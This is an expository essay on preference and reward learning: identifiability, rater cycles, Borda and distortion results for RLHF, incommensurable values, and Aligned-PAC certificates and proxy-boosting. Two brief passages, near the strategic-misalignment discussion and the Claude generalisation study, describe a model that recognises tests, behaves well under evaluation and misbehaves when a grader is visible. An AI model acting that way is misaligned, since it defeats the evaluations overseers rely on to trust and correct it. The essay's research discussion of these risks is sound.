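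Other ambiguities matter when the environment changes. Suppose a door leads to room A or room B with equal probability. Someone who gains 1 point in either room values the door as much as someone who gains 2 points in A and none in B. If the door later always leads to B, it is worth 1 point to the first person and nothing to the second. Joar Skalse, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues catalogued such ambiguities for several kinds of data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that observing a rational agent in enough different environments resolves them.

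*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no number of environments is enough to infer the reward function of a person who may be irrational. The paper describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any R, some planner produces that behaviour from R, for example one that ignores R and always acts as observed. So behaviour alone does not rule out any reward function.

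Because of this, a system that serves the person has no good worst-case guarantee. A policy's regret under R and its regret under −R always add up to the difference between the best and worst achievable values of R. Whatever the system does, its regret is at least half that difference under either R or −R.

Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both p and R. Take the gambler, and suppose the sensible explanation is that he wants to keep his money but cannot resist betting. At least three others fit his behaviour exactly:

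- He wants nothing, and his planner is just a list of what he does in each situation.
- He wants to do whatever he is doing at each moment, and he is perfectly rational.
- He wants to lose his money, and his planner reverses the sign of every reward before applying the same biases as in the sensible explanation.

None of these explanations takes a much longer program than the sensible one. A program that contains p and R needs only a few more instructions to apply p to R and so produce the behaviour. A few more instructions turn the behaviour into either of the first two explanations on the list. The explanation that he wants to lose money only requires adding two minus signs.

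The proof leaves some room for doubt because "not much longer" means longer by at most a constant, which depends on the programming language. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, a difference of 10 bits makes one explanation about 1,000 times as likely as another. Some languages would therefore favour the sensible explanation over its reverse, but choosing a language for that reason assumes something about what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than the degenerate ones, because a sensible explanation must specify the size of every bias.

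"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" leaves open the possibility of inferring preferences from behavior with further assumptions. People often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally, so they must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. Even the modest assumption that people choose the better of two options more often than not rules out the reversed explanation, in which they consistently choose what they least want. The Bradley–Terry model assumes much more, since it converts every choice frequency into an exact difference in reward.

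Developers cannot tell from the data whether such an assumption is right. If the gambler bets on 88% of evenings, the Bradley–Terry model implies that betting is worth 2 points more to him than staying at home, and a longer record only makes this estimate more precise. Developers could ask him, but his answer is also behaviour, and to interpret it they must assume that he knows what he wants and reports it truthfully. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

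### Three raters and a cycle

Suppose three raters have clear preferences and report them accurately. They rank answers A, B and C as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, which makes the majority preferences a Condorcet cycle.

No single score for each answer can reproduce these votes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate of 2/3 requires a score difference of ln 2, or about 0.69. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) point out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that the differences from A to B, B to C and C back to A must add up to zero, but the votes would make them add up to 2.08.

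The best the model can do is give all three answers the same score. The loss is convex and stays the same if we rename A, B and C in a circle, so averaging any best set of scores over the three renamings gives an equally good set in which all the scores are equal. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, with a log loss of ln 2 = 0.693. A model that predicted each pair separately could reach

−(2/3) ln(2/3) − (1/3) ln(1/3) = 0.637.

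With more comparisons, we could estimate the three win rates more precisely, but the gap of 0.057 would remain. The gap is an approximation error, because the class of single-score models does not contain the right model.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair of answers is tied, scores can put the majority's choice higher in every pair exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Without a cycle, one answer beats all the others, so it can have the highest score. Removing it and repeating the argument ranks the rest.

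Cycles are almost certain if raters rank many answers at random. Three such raters produce a cycle among three given answers with probability 1/18. If 300 answers are divided into 100 separate groups of three, the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)^100, or 99.7%. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result when some answers are more popular than others, as long as the differences in popularity stay within fixed limits. These limits can be wide, but the guaranteed probability of a cycle for a given number of answers depends on them and on the number of raters. A cycle among mediocre answers does little harm if one good answer beats them all, but in their model the probability that any answer beats all the others tends to zero as the number of answers grows.

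Real ratings contain some of this inconsistency. Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's excess loss into a part due to different answers having identical features and a part due to preferences that no score can fit. On ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot dialogues, the second part grew as they gave the model more detailed features, and the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A perfectly fitted single-score model could ignore the extra detail and do at least as well as before, so the rise in total loss beyond that level must be due to something other than the use of a single score, such as imperfect fitting.

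Giving A, B and C equal scores may also not be a mistake. If each rater values their favourite at 1, their second choice at 0.9 and the last at 0, all three answers have the same average value. But if the rater who prefers A cares ten times as much as the others, A has the highest average value, even though the votes are the same.

### How a fitted score combines disagreeing raters

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows how the fitted score ranks answers when raters disagree. If data is unlimited and every pair of answers is compared equally often, the score ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the others.

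At the scores that minimize the loss, a slight change to any one score leaves the loss unchanged to first order. This happens only when the model's average predicted win rate for that answer equals its real one. Since the predicted win rate rises with the score, an answer with a higher real win rate must have a higher score.

The Borda count can pick a poor answer. Suppose three raters value A at 1, B at 0.1 and C at 0, while two others value B at 0.2, C at 0.1 and A at 0.

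| Answer | Average value | Wins against the others | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 60% against B, 60% against C | 0.60 |
| B | 0.14 | 40% against A, 100% against C | 0.70 |
| C | 0.04 | 40% against A, 0% against B | 0.20 |

B ranks first under the fitted score, even though A has by far the highest average value and wins a majority against each rival. If developers removed C from the comparisons, A would come first, so the result depends on which other answers the raters see. The three raters who prefer A could also exploit this by claiming to like C better than B, which would lower B's count to 0.40 and make A win.

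A majority can also outvote a minority that has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Suppose information about a grant for poorer students is worth 1 point to each of the 20% of users who need it, and annoys each of the others enough to count as a loss of 0.05 points. Showing it produces an average gain of 0.16 points per user, but 80% of raters vote against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

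The fitted score ranks answers by average value if people's disagreements have the same random distribution for every answer. But in general, no method that uses only comparisons between answers can recover that ranking, because a choice does not show how much the person cares.

Siththaranjan and colleagues train models that predict a range of values for each answer. They tested this on data in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels showing which was which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of prompts designed to break a chatbot's safety training. When answers were scored by the low end of their predicted range, one version of the new model made this error for 13.4% of the prompts, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Scoring by the low end reduces the damage from disagreement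 between raters, but someone must still choose how much weight to give the most negative opinion.

### How much average utility is lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) take average utility across users as the target and ask how far a method can fall short of it. Each user assigns each answer a value between 0 and 1. Users choose between answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, with the difference in value multiplied by β, so a higher β makes them more likely to choose the answer they value more. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

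Some distortion is unavoidable. Let β = 5, and suppose 2.5% of users value answer a at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 97.5% value a at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one then cancel out, so every pair of answers splits 50–50. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can find a, even with unlimited users. But a's average utility is 0.025, about 2.5 times that of any other answer. In general, when there are many answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

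(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion anyone can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without a KL constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

More decisive users make the problem worse, because someone who almost always chooses the slightly better answer reveals little about how much better it is. Several comparisons from the same user could help a method recognise the minority. In that case, Gölz and colleagues prove the limit only for methods that rarely choose an answer that loses to every other one, which include RLHF and most respected voting rules.

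Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion without fitting a score. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy within the same KL distance of the reference policy. In the rater cycle, without a KL limit, it chooses each of A, B and C a third of the time. The proof is that the Nash policy wins at least half of the time against the policy with the highest average utility, and for a given β a policy can do that only if its own average utility is not too much lower.

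A KL constraint can make RLHF far worse. Let β = 10, and suppose one user in 5,000 values answer b at 1 and answers a and c at 0, while all other users value c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. If raters almost always compare a and b with c, and hardly ever with each other, the fitted scores of a and b depend on how often each beats c. Answer b wins about 2.5 of every 10,000 comparisons with c, because of the few users who prefer it, and a wins about 2.2. So b gets the higher score, although a's average utility is 500 times as high. This does no harm if the chatbot can choose c. But if the reference policy almost never writes c, the KL constraint rules it out, and RLHF chooses b over a.

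Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this failure comes from a mismatch between the distribution of answers people compare and the distribution the reference policy generates. They study RLHF with a cap on the learned rewards and find that, in a representative case, its distortion is proportional to β × B, up to logarithmic factors, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. When the distributions match, the distortion is at most proportional to β, as for Nash learning. The extreme example is therefore a poor guide to standard RLHF, in which the reference policy generates the answers people compare. The example is more relevant when developers reuse comparisons of another model's answers.

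All these results assume that average utility is the right target and that a utility of 0.5 means the same for one person as for another. The average can also be high while one group does badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) considers whether a distortion guarantee can hold for many overlapping groups at once.

### Incomparable values and vague concepts

A single person may also have values that no score can represent. Suppose someone is choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a musician, and neither seems better. If the two were equal, an extra £100 a year for the lawyer would make law the better choice. For most people it would not, so the careers are not equal either. Scores cannot represent this because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

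In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz called such options incommensurable. He argued that part of valuing some things is refusing to compare them with certain others, so someone willing to trade a friendship for money does not fully understand what friendship is.

Ruth Chang argued in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that such options are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Mozart was clearly a greater artist than a very bad painter, so the two are comparable. We can imagine improving the painter in tiny steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. No tiny step seems able to make two artists incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Since neither is better and they are not equal, they are on a par.

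Chang's argument resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else. John Broome proposed in 1997 that "better than" is itself vague, so in hard cases no fact settles which option is better. Alternatively, one career may really be better and the person does not know which. In that case, U exists and better evidence could reveal it. If Broome is right, there are many equally acceptable ways to make "better" precise, and a guarantee is safe to rely on only if it holds for all of them.

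Many words in safety policies are vague in the same way, including "harmful", "manipulative" and "fair". In *Measurement and Fairness*, Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach (2021) treat such concepts as constructs, which researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can measure. They borrow tests of reliability and construct validity from the social sciences. A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when repeated. Its construct validity is how well it captures the concept. For example, a harmfulness score should cover every aspect of harm, agree with other accepted measures, and not depend on irrelevant features such as an answer's length. Researchers should also consider what happens when people start to use the score.

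These tests can expose a bad measure, but passing them does not prove that a score measures the concept. However large the sample, a PAC guarantee on a harmfulness score is therefore not a guarantee about harm without a separate argument that the score is valid. People may also disagree about what the concept means. Jacobs and Wallach point out that fairness is contested in this way, so some disputes about fairness measures are about what fairness means.

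*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), rejects preferences as the target. It argues that preferences leave out much of the meaning of people's values, and that utility functions ignore the possibility that values are incommensurable. It proposes that AI systems instead follow norms suited to their social roles, such as the role of assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those norms. This removes the need to rank every outcome, since a good assistant does not have to know whether law is better than music. But norms such as "take reasonable care" are vague too, and the negotiators may disagree. The proposal makes a guarantee easier only where people can apply the norms consistently.

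### The case for a single number

Economists have a well-known argument that U exists after all. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet four conditions, the expected value of some utility function represents those preferences. The conditions are that the agent can compare any two gambles, its preferences never form a cycle, mixing two gambles with the same third one does not change which of the two it prefers, and no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another.

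An agent that violates these conditions may harm itself. Someone who finds the two careers incomparable might swap the better-paid legal job for music and then swap music for the original legal job, ending up £100 a year worse off. The person can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down, so incomparability does not force anyone into a loss.

A more practical argument is that a deployed system has to act. A self-driving car makes some trade-off between speed and safety whether or not anyone has written it down, and writing it down at least lets people inspect it.

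John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the preferences of the group and of every member meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. In the rater cycle, using a weighted sum would replace the contradictory majority votes with three consistent totals.

These theorems prove less than developers need. They require that an agent can compare any two options, which Raz denies. Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, and choosing them means deciding how much each person counts. Even if a utility function represents a system's choices, people may not endorse those choices. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that people's own utility function cannot be inferred from their behaviour alone.

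### Guarantees without a single target

A safety guarantee may not need U. If people agree on a set of forbidden outcomes, developers can set the loss to 1 for those outcomes and 0 for everything else. If 3,000 trials then produce no forbidden outcome, the failure rate is below 0.1%, as before, even if nobody can rank the permitted outcomes. Yes-or-no judgements also avoid cycles, because answers can be ranked by the share of raters who accept them. However, a low failure rate does not show that the model is useful.

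When some cases are vague, the failure rate becomes a range. Suppose that of 3,000 answers, none are clearly harmful and 12 are borderline. The rate of clearly harmful answers is below 0.1%. If all the borderline answers count as harmful, the rate is below 0.65%. This higher limit holds wherever people later draw the line between harmful and harmless, as long as the raters recognised every borderline case.

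Developers can treat incomparable values in a similar way. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that a set of utility functions can represent the preferences of an agent that cannot compare every pair of gambles but meets suitable versions of the other conditions. One gamble is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as much expected utility. This ordering is partial, so some pairs have no ranking.

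For example, suppose people accept ten criteria for a good answer, each scored from 0 to 1, but cannot agree on how to weight them. With 10,000 answers from each of two models, Hoeffding's inequality puts all 20 average scores within about 0.018 of their true values, with 95% confidence. If the new model is ahead by more than 0.04 on every criterion, it is better under every possible weighting. Developers can also guarantee a minimum. A model's lowest average score on any criterion, minus the margin of error, is a lower limit on its average score under every weighting. (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua instead give each requirement its own threshold, so that improving on a requirement the model already meets cannot make up for failing another.)

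The disadvantage is that many comparisons produce no winner. If two models were equally likely to be ahead on each of the ten criteria, and the criteria were independent, one model would beat the other on all ten in only 1 of 512 cases. In the rest, someone has to decide how to weight the criteria or accept either model.

To cover U, the guarantee also requires the set to contain U or every acceptable version of it. Adding candidates makes this more likely but weakens the guarantee. If developers assume nothing about people's rationality, the set must contain both R and −R, and any change that improves a policy under one makes it worse under the other. To rule out −R, developers must make an assumption about people that they cannot confirm by observing behaviour.

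## Replacing one objective with many requirements

It is hard to write a single loss for safe and comfortable driving, but much easier to list particular things a car must do, such as stopping fully at stop signs or avoiding a pedestrian who steps into the road. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua proposed Aligned-PAC learning in October 2026 based on this difference. They represent people's intention as a large population of requirements, of which developers see only a sample. The question is whether a model that meets the sampled requirements also meets the rest.

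### Thresholds and weights

A requirement consists of a loss ℓ, a distribution D of cases and a threshold τ. A model meets the requirement if its expected loss on D is at most τ. Let T be a probability distribution over requirements. The Aligned-PAC objective is to minimise

the probability that the model's expected loss exceeds τ, for a requirement drawn from T.

Suppose we require the two driving models from the first section to have a loss of at most 0.12 on ordinary roads and at most 0.05 on hazards. Model B, with losses of 0.11 and 0.01, meets both requirements. Model A, with losses of 0.10 and 0.50, fails on hazards. If A's loss on ordinary roads fell to 0, its average loss would be only 0.0005, but it would still fail on hazards, because beating one threshold by a wide margin doesn't make up for missing another.

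Developers can also set a requirement's weight in T independently of how often its cases occur. Hazards make up 0.1% of driving, but hazard requirements can have half the weight in T.

### Estimating the misalignment gap

A model may meet its training requirements and fail others. To measure the difference, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua score each requirement by the squared amount by which the model misses it:

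R(h; Q) = average of max(0, expected loss − τ)² over requirements drawn from Q.

The misalignment gap is R(h; T) − R(h; T_train), where T_train gives equal weight to each training requirement. A model can have a small gap without meeting the requirements. For example, a model that misses every requirement by 0.5 has a gap of zero, because its risk is 0.25 on both distributions.

Equal allocation is the simplest way to estimate the gap. Developers fix the model, draw N requirements from each distribution and test each requirement on k fresh examples. For losses and thresholds between 0 and 1, N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² and k = 1/ε, both rounded up, give an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 350,000 new requirements and 70 million examples in total. A larger ε would be too coarse to be useful because the risk squares each miss. A model that misses every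 new requirement by 0.1 has a risk of only 0.01.

The number of examples per requirement, k, matters because small samples bias the estimate upwards. Suppose a model fails half the cases of a requirement whose threshold is 0.5, so its true score is 0. Some samples will still have a failure rate above one half, and the squared excess averages 1/(8k) over all samples, or 0.0125 with ten examples. Drawing more requirements does not remove this bias, and it may not cancel between the new requirements and the training ones. The bias is at most 1/(4k), so k has to grow as ε shrinks, and the total number of examples grows like 1/ε³.

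A multilevel estimator reduces this to 1/ε². It scores many requirements on one example each, then adds corrections for going from one example to two, from two to four, and so on. Each correction is the score on a full sample minus the average score on its two halves. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the four losses are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The first half averages 1 and scores 0.25, the second half scores 0, and the full sample averages 0.5 and scores 0. The correction is 0 − 0.125 = −0.125. The sum of the levels has the same expected value as a score on the largest sample. Because the errors of the two halves mostly cancel, the corrections vary less at higher levels, so the estimator needs only a few of the corrections that use large samples.

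The multilevel estimator slows the growth in the number of examples needed as ε shrinks, but it may not help at realistic sizes. With the constants in the proofs, it uses about 440 million examples at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, six times as many as equal allocation. It needs fewer examples only when ε is below about 0.0015. It also needs about 300 times as many new requirements at any accuracy, and requirements may be scarcer than examples if people have to write them. A more careful analysis could lower these figures.

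Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no estimator can improve on the 1/ε² rate in the worst case, either for examples or for new requirements. Even if the exact score of every sampled requirement were known, it would take many draws to distinguish a model that fails 50% of requirements from one that fails 53%, just as it takes many tosses to detect a slightly biased coin. However, the proven minimum at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 is only 156 new requirements, which is far below the upper bound even though both bounds have the same rate.

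### The pass/fail certificate

Developers can use far fewer requirements if they only want to certify that failures are rare. Suppose they want to show, with 95% confidence, that a model misses at most 1% of requirements by more than 0.1. They draw 600 requirements from T, test each on 35 fresh examples, and accept the model only if its average loss is within the threshold for all 600. This takes 21,000 examples, regardless of the network's size.

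If the model misses a requirement by more than 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that it still passes a test of 35 examples with probability at most e^(−0.7), or about 50%. If it misses more than 1% of requirements by that much, each randomly drawn requirement has at least a 0.5% chance of producing a failed test. The probability that 600 draws produce no failed test is then at most 0.995^600, or about 5%. In general, for a margin of γ, a permitted share of missed requirements ε, and a probability of at most δ that no test fails when that share is exceeded, the procedure needs 2 ln(1/δ)/ε requirements with ln 2/(2γ²) examples each.

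Up to 5% of bad models may pass, so acceptance does not mean that a model has a 95% chance of being good. For example, if developers submit only bad models, all the accepted ones will be bad. As with any test, reusing the same requirements after changing the model invalidates the result.

The certificate also allows the model to fail completely on 1% of requirements, and it does not limit misses of 0.1 or less. A margin of 0.1 can be very large for safety. If a requirement allows collisions in 0.1% of hazards, a collision rate of 10% is within the margin. Reducing the margin to 0.001 would take about 208 million examples in total. If each example is either a success or a failure, developers need far fewer when they accept only models with no failures. In that case, 693 examples give at least an even chance of detecting any failure rate above 0.1%, so 600 requirements take about 416,000 examples.

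The test also rejects many good models. Suppose every requirement allows a failure rate of 20% and a model fails only 10% of the time on each. The model has a 98% chance of passing the 35-case test for any one requirement, but only about a five-in-a-million chance of passing all 600 tests. More examples per requirement would fix this. With 300 requirements and 401 examples of each, the certificate is just as strong, and any model whose failure rate is at least 10 percentage points below the limit on every requirement has at least a 90% chance of passing. This halves the number of requirements but takes about six times as many examples in total.

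In an earlier paper with Shaked Shammah, *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argued that a theory of alignment should treat strategic misalignment separately, because otherwise it would classify all technology as unsafe. The new framework counts all violations the same way, whatever their cause, but the cause still matters for the certificate, because a model that recognises tests could meet all 600 requirements during testing and then violate them in use.

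### Proxy-boosting

Training on the average loss over all requirements would bring back the old problem, since a gain on one could pay for a failure on another. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who call requirements proxies, propose proxy-boosting instead. It starts with equal weights on the n training requirements and repeats three steps:

1. Train a model to minimise the weighted average of the losses.
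2. Test the model on fresh examples of each requirement, and calculate its violation v, the average loss minus the threshold.
3. Multiply each requirement's weight by e^(ηv), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

Requirements that the models fail to meet get more weight, so later models have to do better on them. After B rounds, the system keeps all B models and picks one at random each time someone uses it.

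The guarantee needs two assumptions. The first is that some single model in the class beats almost every threshold by at least γ. The second is that for any weights, training returns a model whose weighted average loss is within ξ of the lowest possible, where ξ is less than γ. The weighted average violation is then at most −ρ in every round, where ρ = γ − ξ. If the models kept missing one requirement, its weight would grow exponentially until it dominated the average, and a negative average would then be impossible. With η = ρ/2 and

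B ≥ 32 ln((n + 1)/δ)/ρ²

rounds, the random ensemble beats every training threshold by at least ρ/4, with probability at least 1 − δ.

For 600 requirements, ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this means training about 30,000 models. The number is so high because the weights change slowly. If two equally weighted requirements have violations of 0.2 and −0.2, one round moves their weights from 50% each to 50.5% and 49.5%. Even if developers could measure every violation exactly, the same proof would require almost 1,300 rounds just to reach the thresholds. The second assumption is also demanding, because no theorem shows that training a large network comes close to the lowest possible loss for even one set of weights.

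The guarantee covers the ensemble's expected loss, not the loss of each model in it. Suppose one model has a loss of 0 on hazards and 0.4 on ordinary roads, another has the reverse, and both thresholds are 0.25. Choosing between them with equal probability gives an expected loss of 0.2 on each requirement, so the ensemble meets both even though each model fails one. A passenger whose car uses the second model still faces a loss of 0.4 on hazards.

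The guarantee also covers only the n training requirements. Every weight, test and violation in the proof belongs to one of them, so the ensemble could behave well on those cases and badly on all others. Developers can check for this afterwards by running the pass/fail test on new requirements, but they cannot predict the result from the theorem.

### Constrained and multi-distribution learning

The idea of giving each requirement its own loss, distribution and threshold comes from constrained learning. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) minimises one main loss subject to a fixed list of requirements. For example, a classifier might have to be accurate on ordinary images while keeping its average loss on deliberately altered images below a limit. Some of the paper's requirements apply to an average, and others to almost every individual case.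 *Everywhere Learning* (2026) develops the second type further.

Chamon and Ribeiro prove that a class is learnable under such requirements exactly when it is learnable without them. As in ordinary learning, this takes on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples from each distribution, where d is the VC dimension. Their learning rule applies the original thresholds to the sample, so if the best model meets a threshold exactly, sampling noise will exclude it about half the time, and the only alternative may be much worse. Relaxing the thresholds on the sample by the margin of error solves this problem for requirements on averages.

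Finding a model that meets the requirements can still be hard. Developers often train on the main loss plus a fixed penalty for each violation, but no choice of penalties is guaranteed to produce a neural network that both performs well and stays within the limits. Chamon and Ribeiro therefore adjust the penalties during training, as proxy-boosting adjusts its weights.

In multi-distribution learning, one model must do well on every distribution in a list. Avrim Blum and colleagues introduced a version in 2017 that uses boosting-style reweighting. Binghui Peng proved in 2024 that learning k distributions takes about (d + k)/ε² examples in total, apart from a slowly growing factor, if the learner can choose which distribution to sample next. Learning each distribution separately would replace d + k with d × k. With d = 1,000 and k = 600, that is 600,000 instead of 1,600. Rothblum and Yona,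 in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, study a related goal, a single predictor whose loss for every listed group is close to the best possible for that group. In all of this work, the list is complete before training starts.

### How many requirements are enough for learning?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many training requirements a learner needs before success on them extends to the rest of T. For a finite class of models, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number, but it is too large to be useful for large networks. A network with a billion 16-bit weights would need about 550 billion requirements sampled from T to guarantee that the share it violates in the sample is within 10 percentage points of the share it violates in T, even if developers knew its exact expected loss on each sampled requirement.

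Any better answer has to assume something about how models generalise. *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) analyses an economic model in which an agent learns the right action in some situations and adjusts its bias, which then guides it in all others. If the bias can be any function, this generalisation has no value to the person who chose the training situations. Similarly, if a class can meet or miss every unseen requirement regardless of how it does on the training requirements, meeting those gives no guarantee about the rest.

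Jonathan Baxter's model of inductive bias learning (2000) also samples at two levels. The learner receives several tasks drawn from a distribution, with examples of each, and chooses a hypothesis class that suits them all. Baxter proved how many tasks are enough for that class to suit new tasks too. But his learner then fits a separate model to each new task, using examples of it, whereas in Aligned-PAC learning a single model must meet new requirements without further training.

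*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) comes closer, although Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do not cite it. It assumes that training and deployment settings, such as hospitals or the sites of wildlife cameras, come from one distribution of settings. The goal is to find a model whose loss is at most t in a fraction α of settings, with t as low as possible. The paper proves that with enough settings and enough examples from each, the value of t measured in training is close to the true value for every model in the class at once. The theorem uses one loss function and one t for all settings, but a single loss function can cover all the requirements if each example's label also records its requirement's loss and threshold. However, the bound depends on the hypothesis class, so it may be as hard to make useful for large networks as other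 uniform convergence bounds.

*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a different setting, in which the learner starts from a fairly good model and the unknown reward belongs to a known class. The learner can find a good response with probability as close to 1 as desired exactly when a quantity the paper calls the alignment dimension of the reward class is finite. No similar test exists yet for Aligned-PAC learning.

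### A kind of requirement that nobody wrote

All these guarantees are relative to T. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer questions about medicines. Its staff use an AI system to generate requirements, such as "at most 5% of answers about ibuprofen give a wrong dose". Nobody mentions children, so every requirement concerns adults. The trained model always gives the correct adult dose, but it gives that same dose for small children.

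This model violates no requirement in T, so its misalignment gap is zero and it would pass the certificate with 600 requirements or 600 million. But if 2% of real questions are about children and the hospital receives 10,000 questions a day, about 200 answers a day could be dangerous. The theorems still hold, because they don't cover requirements to which T gives no probability.

To turn the certificate into a guarantee about the hospital's intention, we need to know how much is missing. Suppose that, after thinking it through, the staff would give a share c of the total weight to kinds of requirement that T leaves out. If the model violates at most a fraction ε of the requirements in T, the fraction it violates overall can be as high as

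(1 − c)ε + c.

With ε = 1% and c = 5%, this is almost 6%. The staff can make ε as small as their resources allow by sampling from T, but they cannot learn c this way.

T must also give each kind of requirement enough weight. If requirements about children's doses make up 0.1% of T, there is a 55% chance that none of the 600 sampled requirements is about them. If the staff think their weight should be 10%, then T underweights them by a factor of 100, and the first transfer bound applies with C = 100. To guarantee that the model violates at most 1% of requirements under the proper weights, the staff would need to certify a violation rate of at most 0.01% under T, which takes about 60,000 sampled requirements. An AI generator could cause this imbalance without anyone noticing by writing hundreds of near-duplicate requirements about politeness.

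The staff can avoid choosing weights by separately certifying each kind of requirement they can name. With 20 kinds, they need about 1,200 requirements per kind, or 24,000 in total, to be 95% confident in all the certificates together. This does not help with kinds that nobody has named.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a real model with a similar pattern. In August 2026, Anthropic researchers led by Richard Qi reported on a version of Claude that they had trained on the worst environments they could find, which rewarded cheating. On alignment tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It could be made to give such help when the prompt said that its work would be graded and the grader was clearly visible in its environment. A population of requirements without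 graded tasks would not have revealed this behavior. Because the researchers set out to produce a badly behaved model, the result does not indicate how common such gaps are.

Thresholds reduce one danger of leaving a requirement off the list. In the earlier example of an app's speed and privacy, maximising speed drove privacy to its minimum. If the only requirement is a speed of at least 20, a developer can meet it using spare effort, without reducing privacy. But an app with a speed of 20 and almost no privacy satisfies the Aligned-PAC objective equally well. Proxy-boosting also loses part of the benefit of thresholds, because each round minimises an ordinary weighted loss, which keeps rewarding speed beyond the threshold.

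The probability of violating a requirement is a single number calculated from T, which is a formal object. Maier and colleagues claim that no formal objective fully captures what developers intend, so their claim applies to T as much as to a single loss. If people disagree about what they want, they may also disagree about which requirements belong in T and how much weight each should have. Still, a list of requirements is easier to correct than a single loss. Once someone notices that the list omits children, the hospital can add them without working out how much a wrong dose matters compared with an impolite answer.

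Other approaches to safety guarantees depend on a similar choice. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proves results about an agent that learns from its environment how to resolve conflicts between objectives. It notes that the agent can learn bad conduct as effectively as good conduct, depending on how the environment is designed. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, explains how the Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure from a network's internal structure, without observing one. This could detect failures too rare for any test to find, but the estimate also requires a description of the inputs the model will receive.

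Developers may be able to estimate how many kinds of requirement they have missed with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team lists 50 kinds, another lists 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team has found 40% of the first team's kinds. If the teams worked independently and every kind was equally easy to think of, the second team's 40 kinds should also be about 40% of all kinds. That suggests a total of 100, of which the teams have found 70 and missed 30. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest using an AI agent to write requirements, but warn that it may share blind spots with the model being trained. Blind spots shared between the two teams would also make the estimate of missing kinds too low. If both teams used the same AI generator, they might have 38 kinds in common, and the method would suggest that less than one kind was missing.
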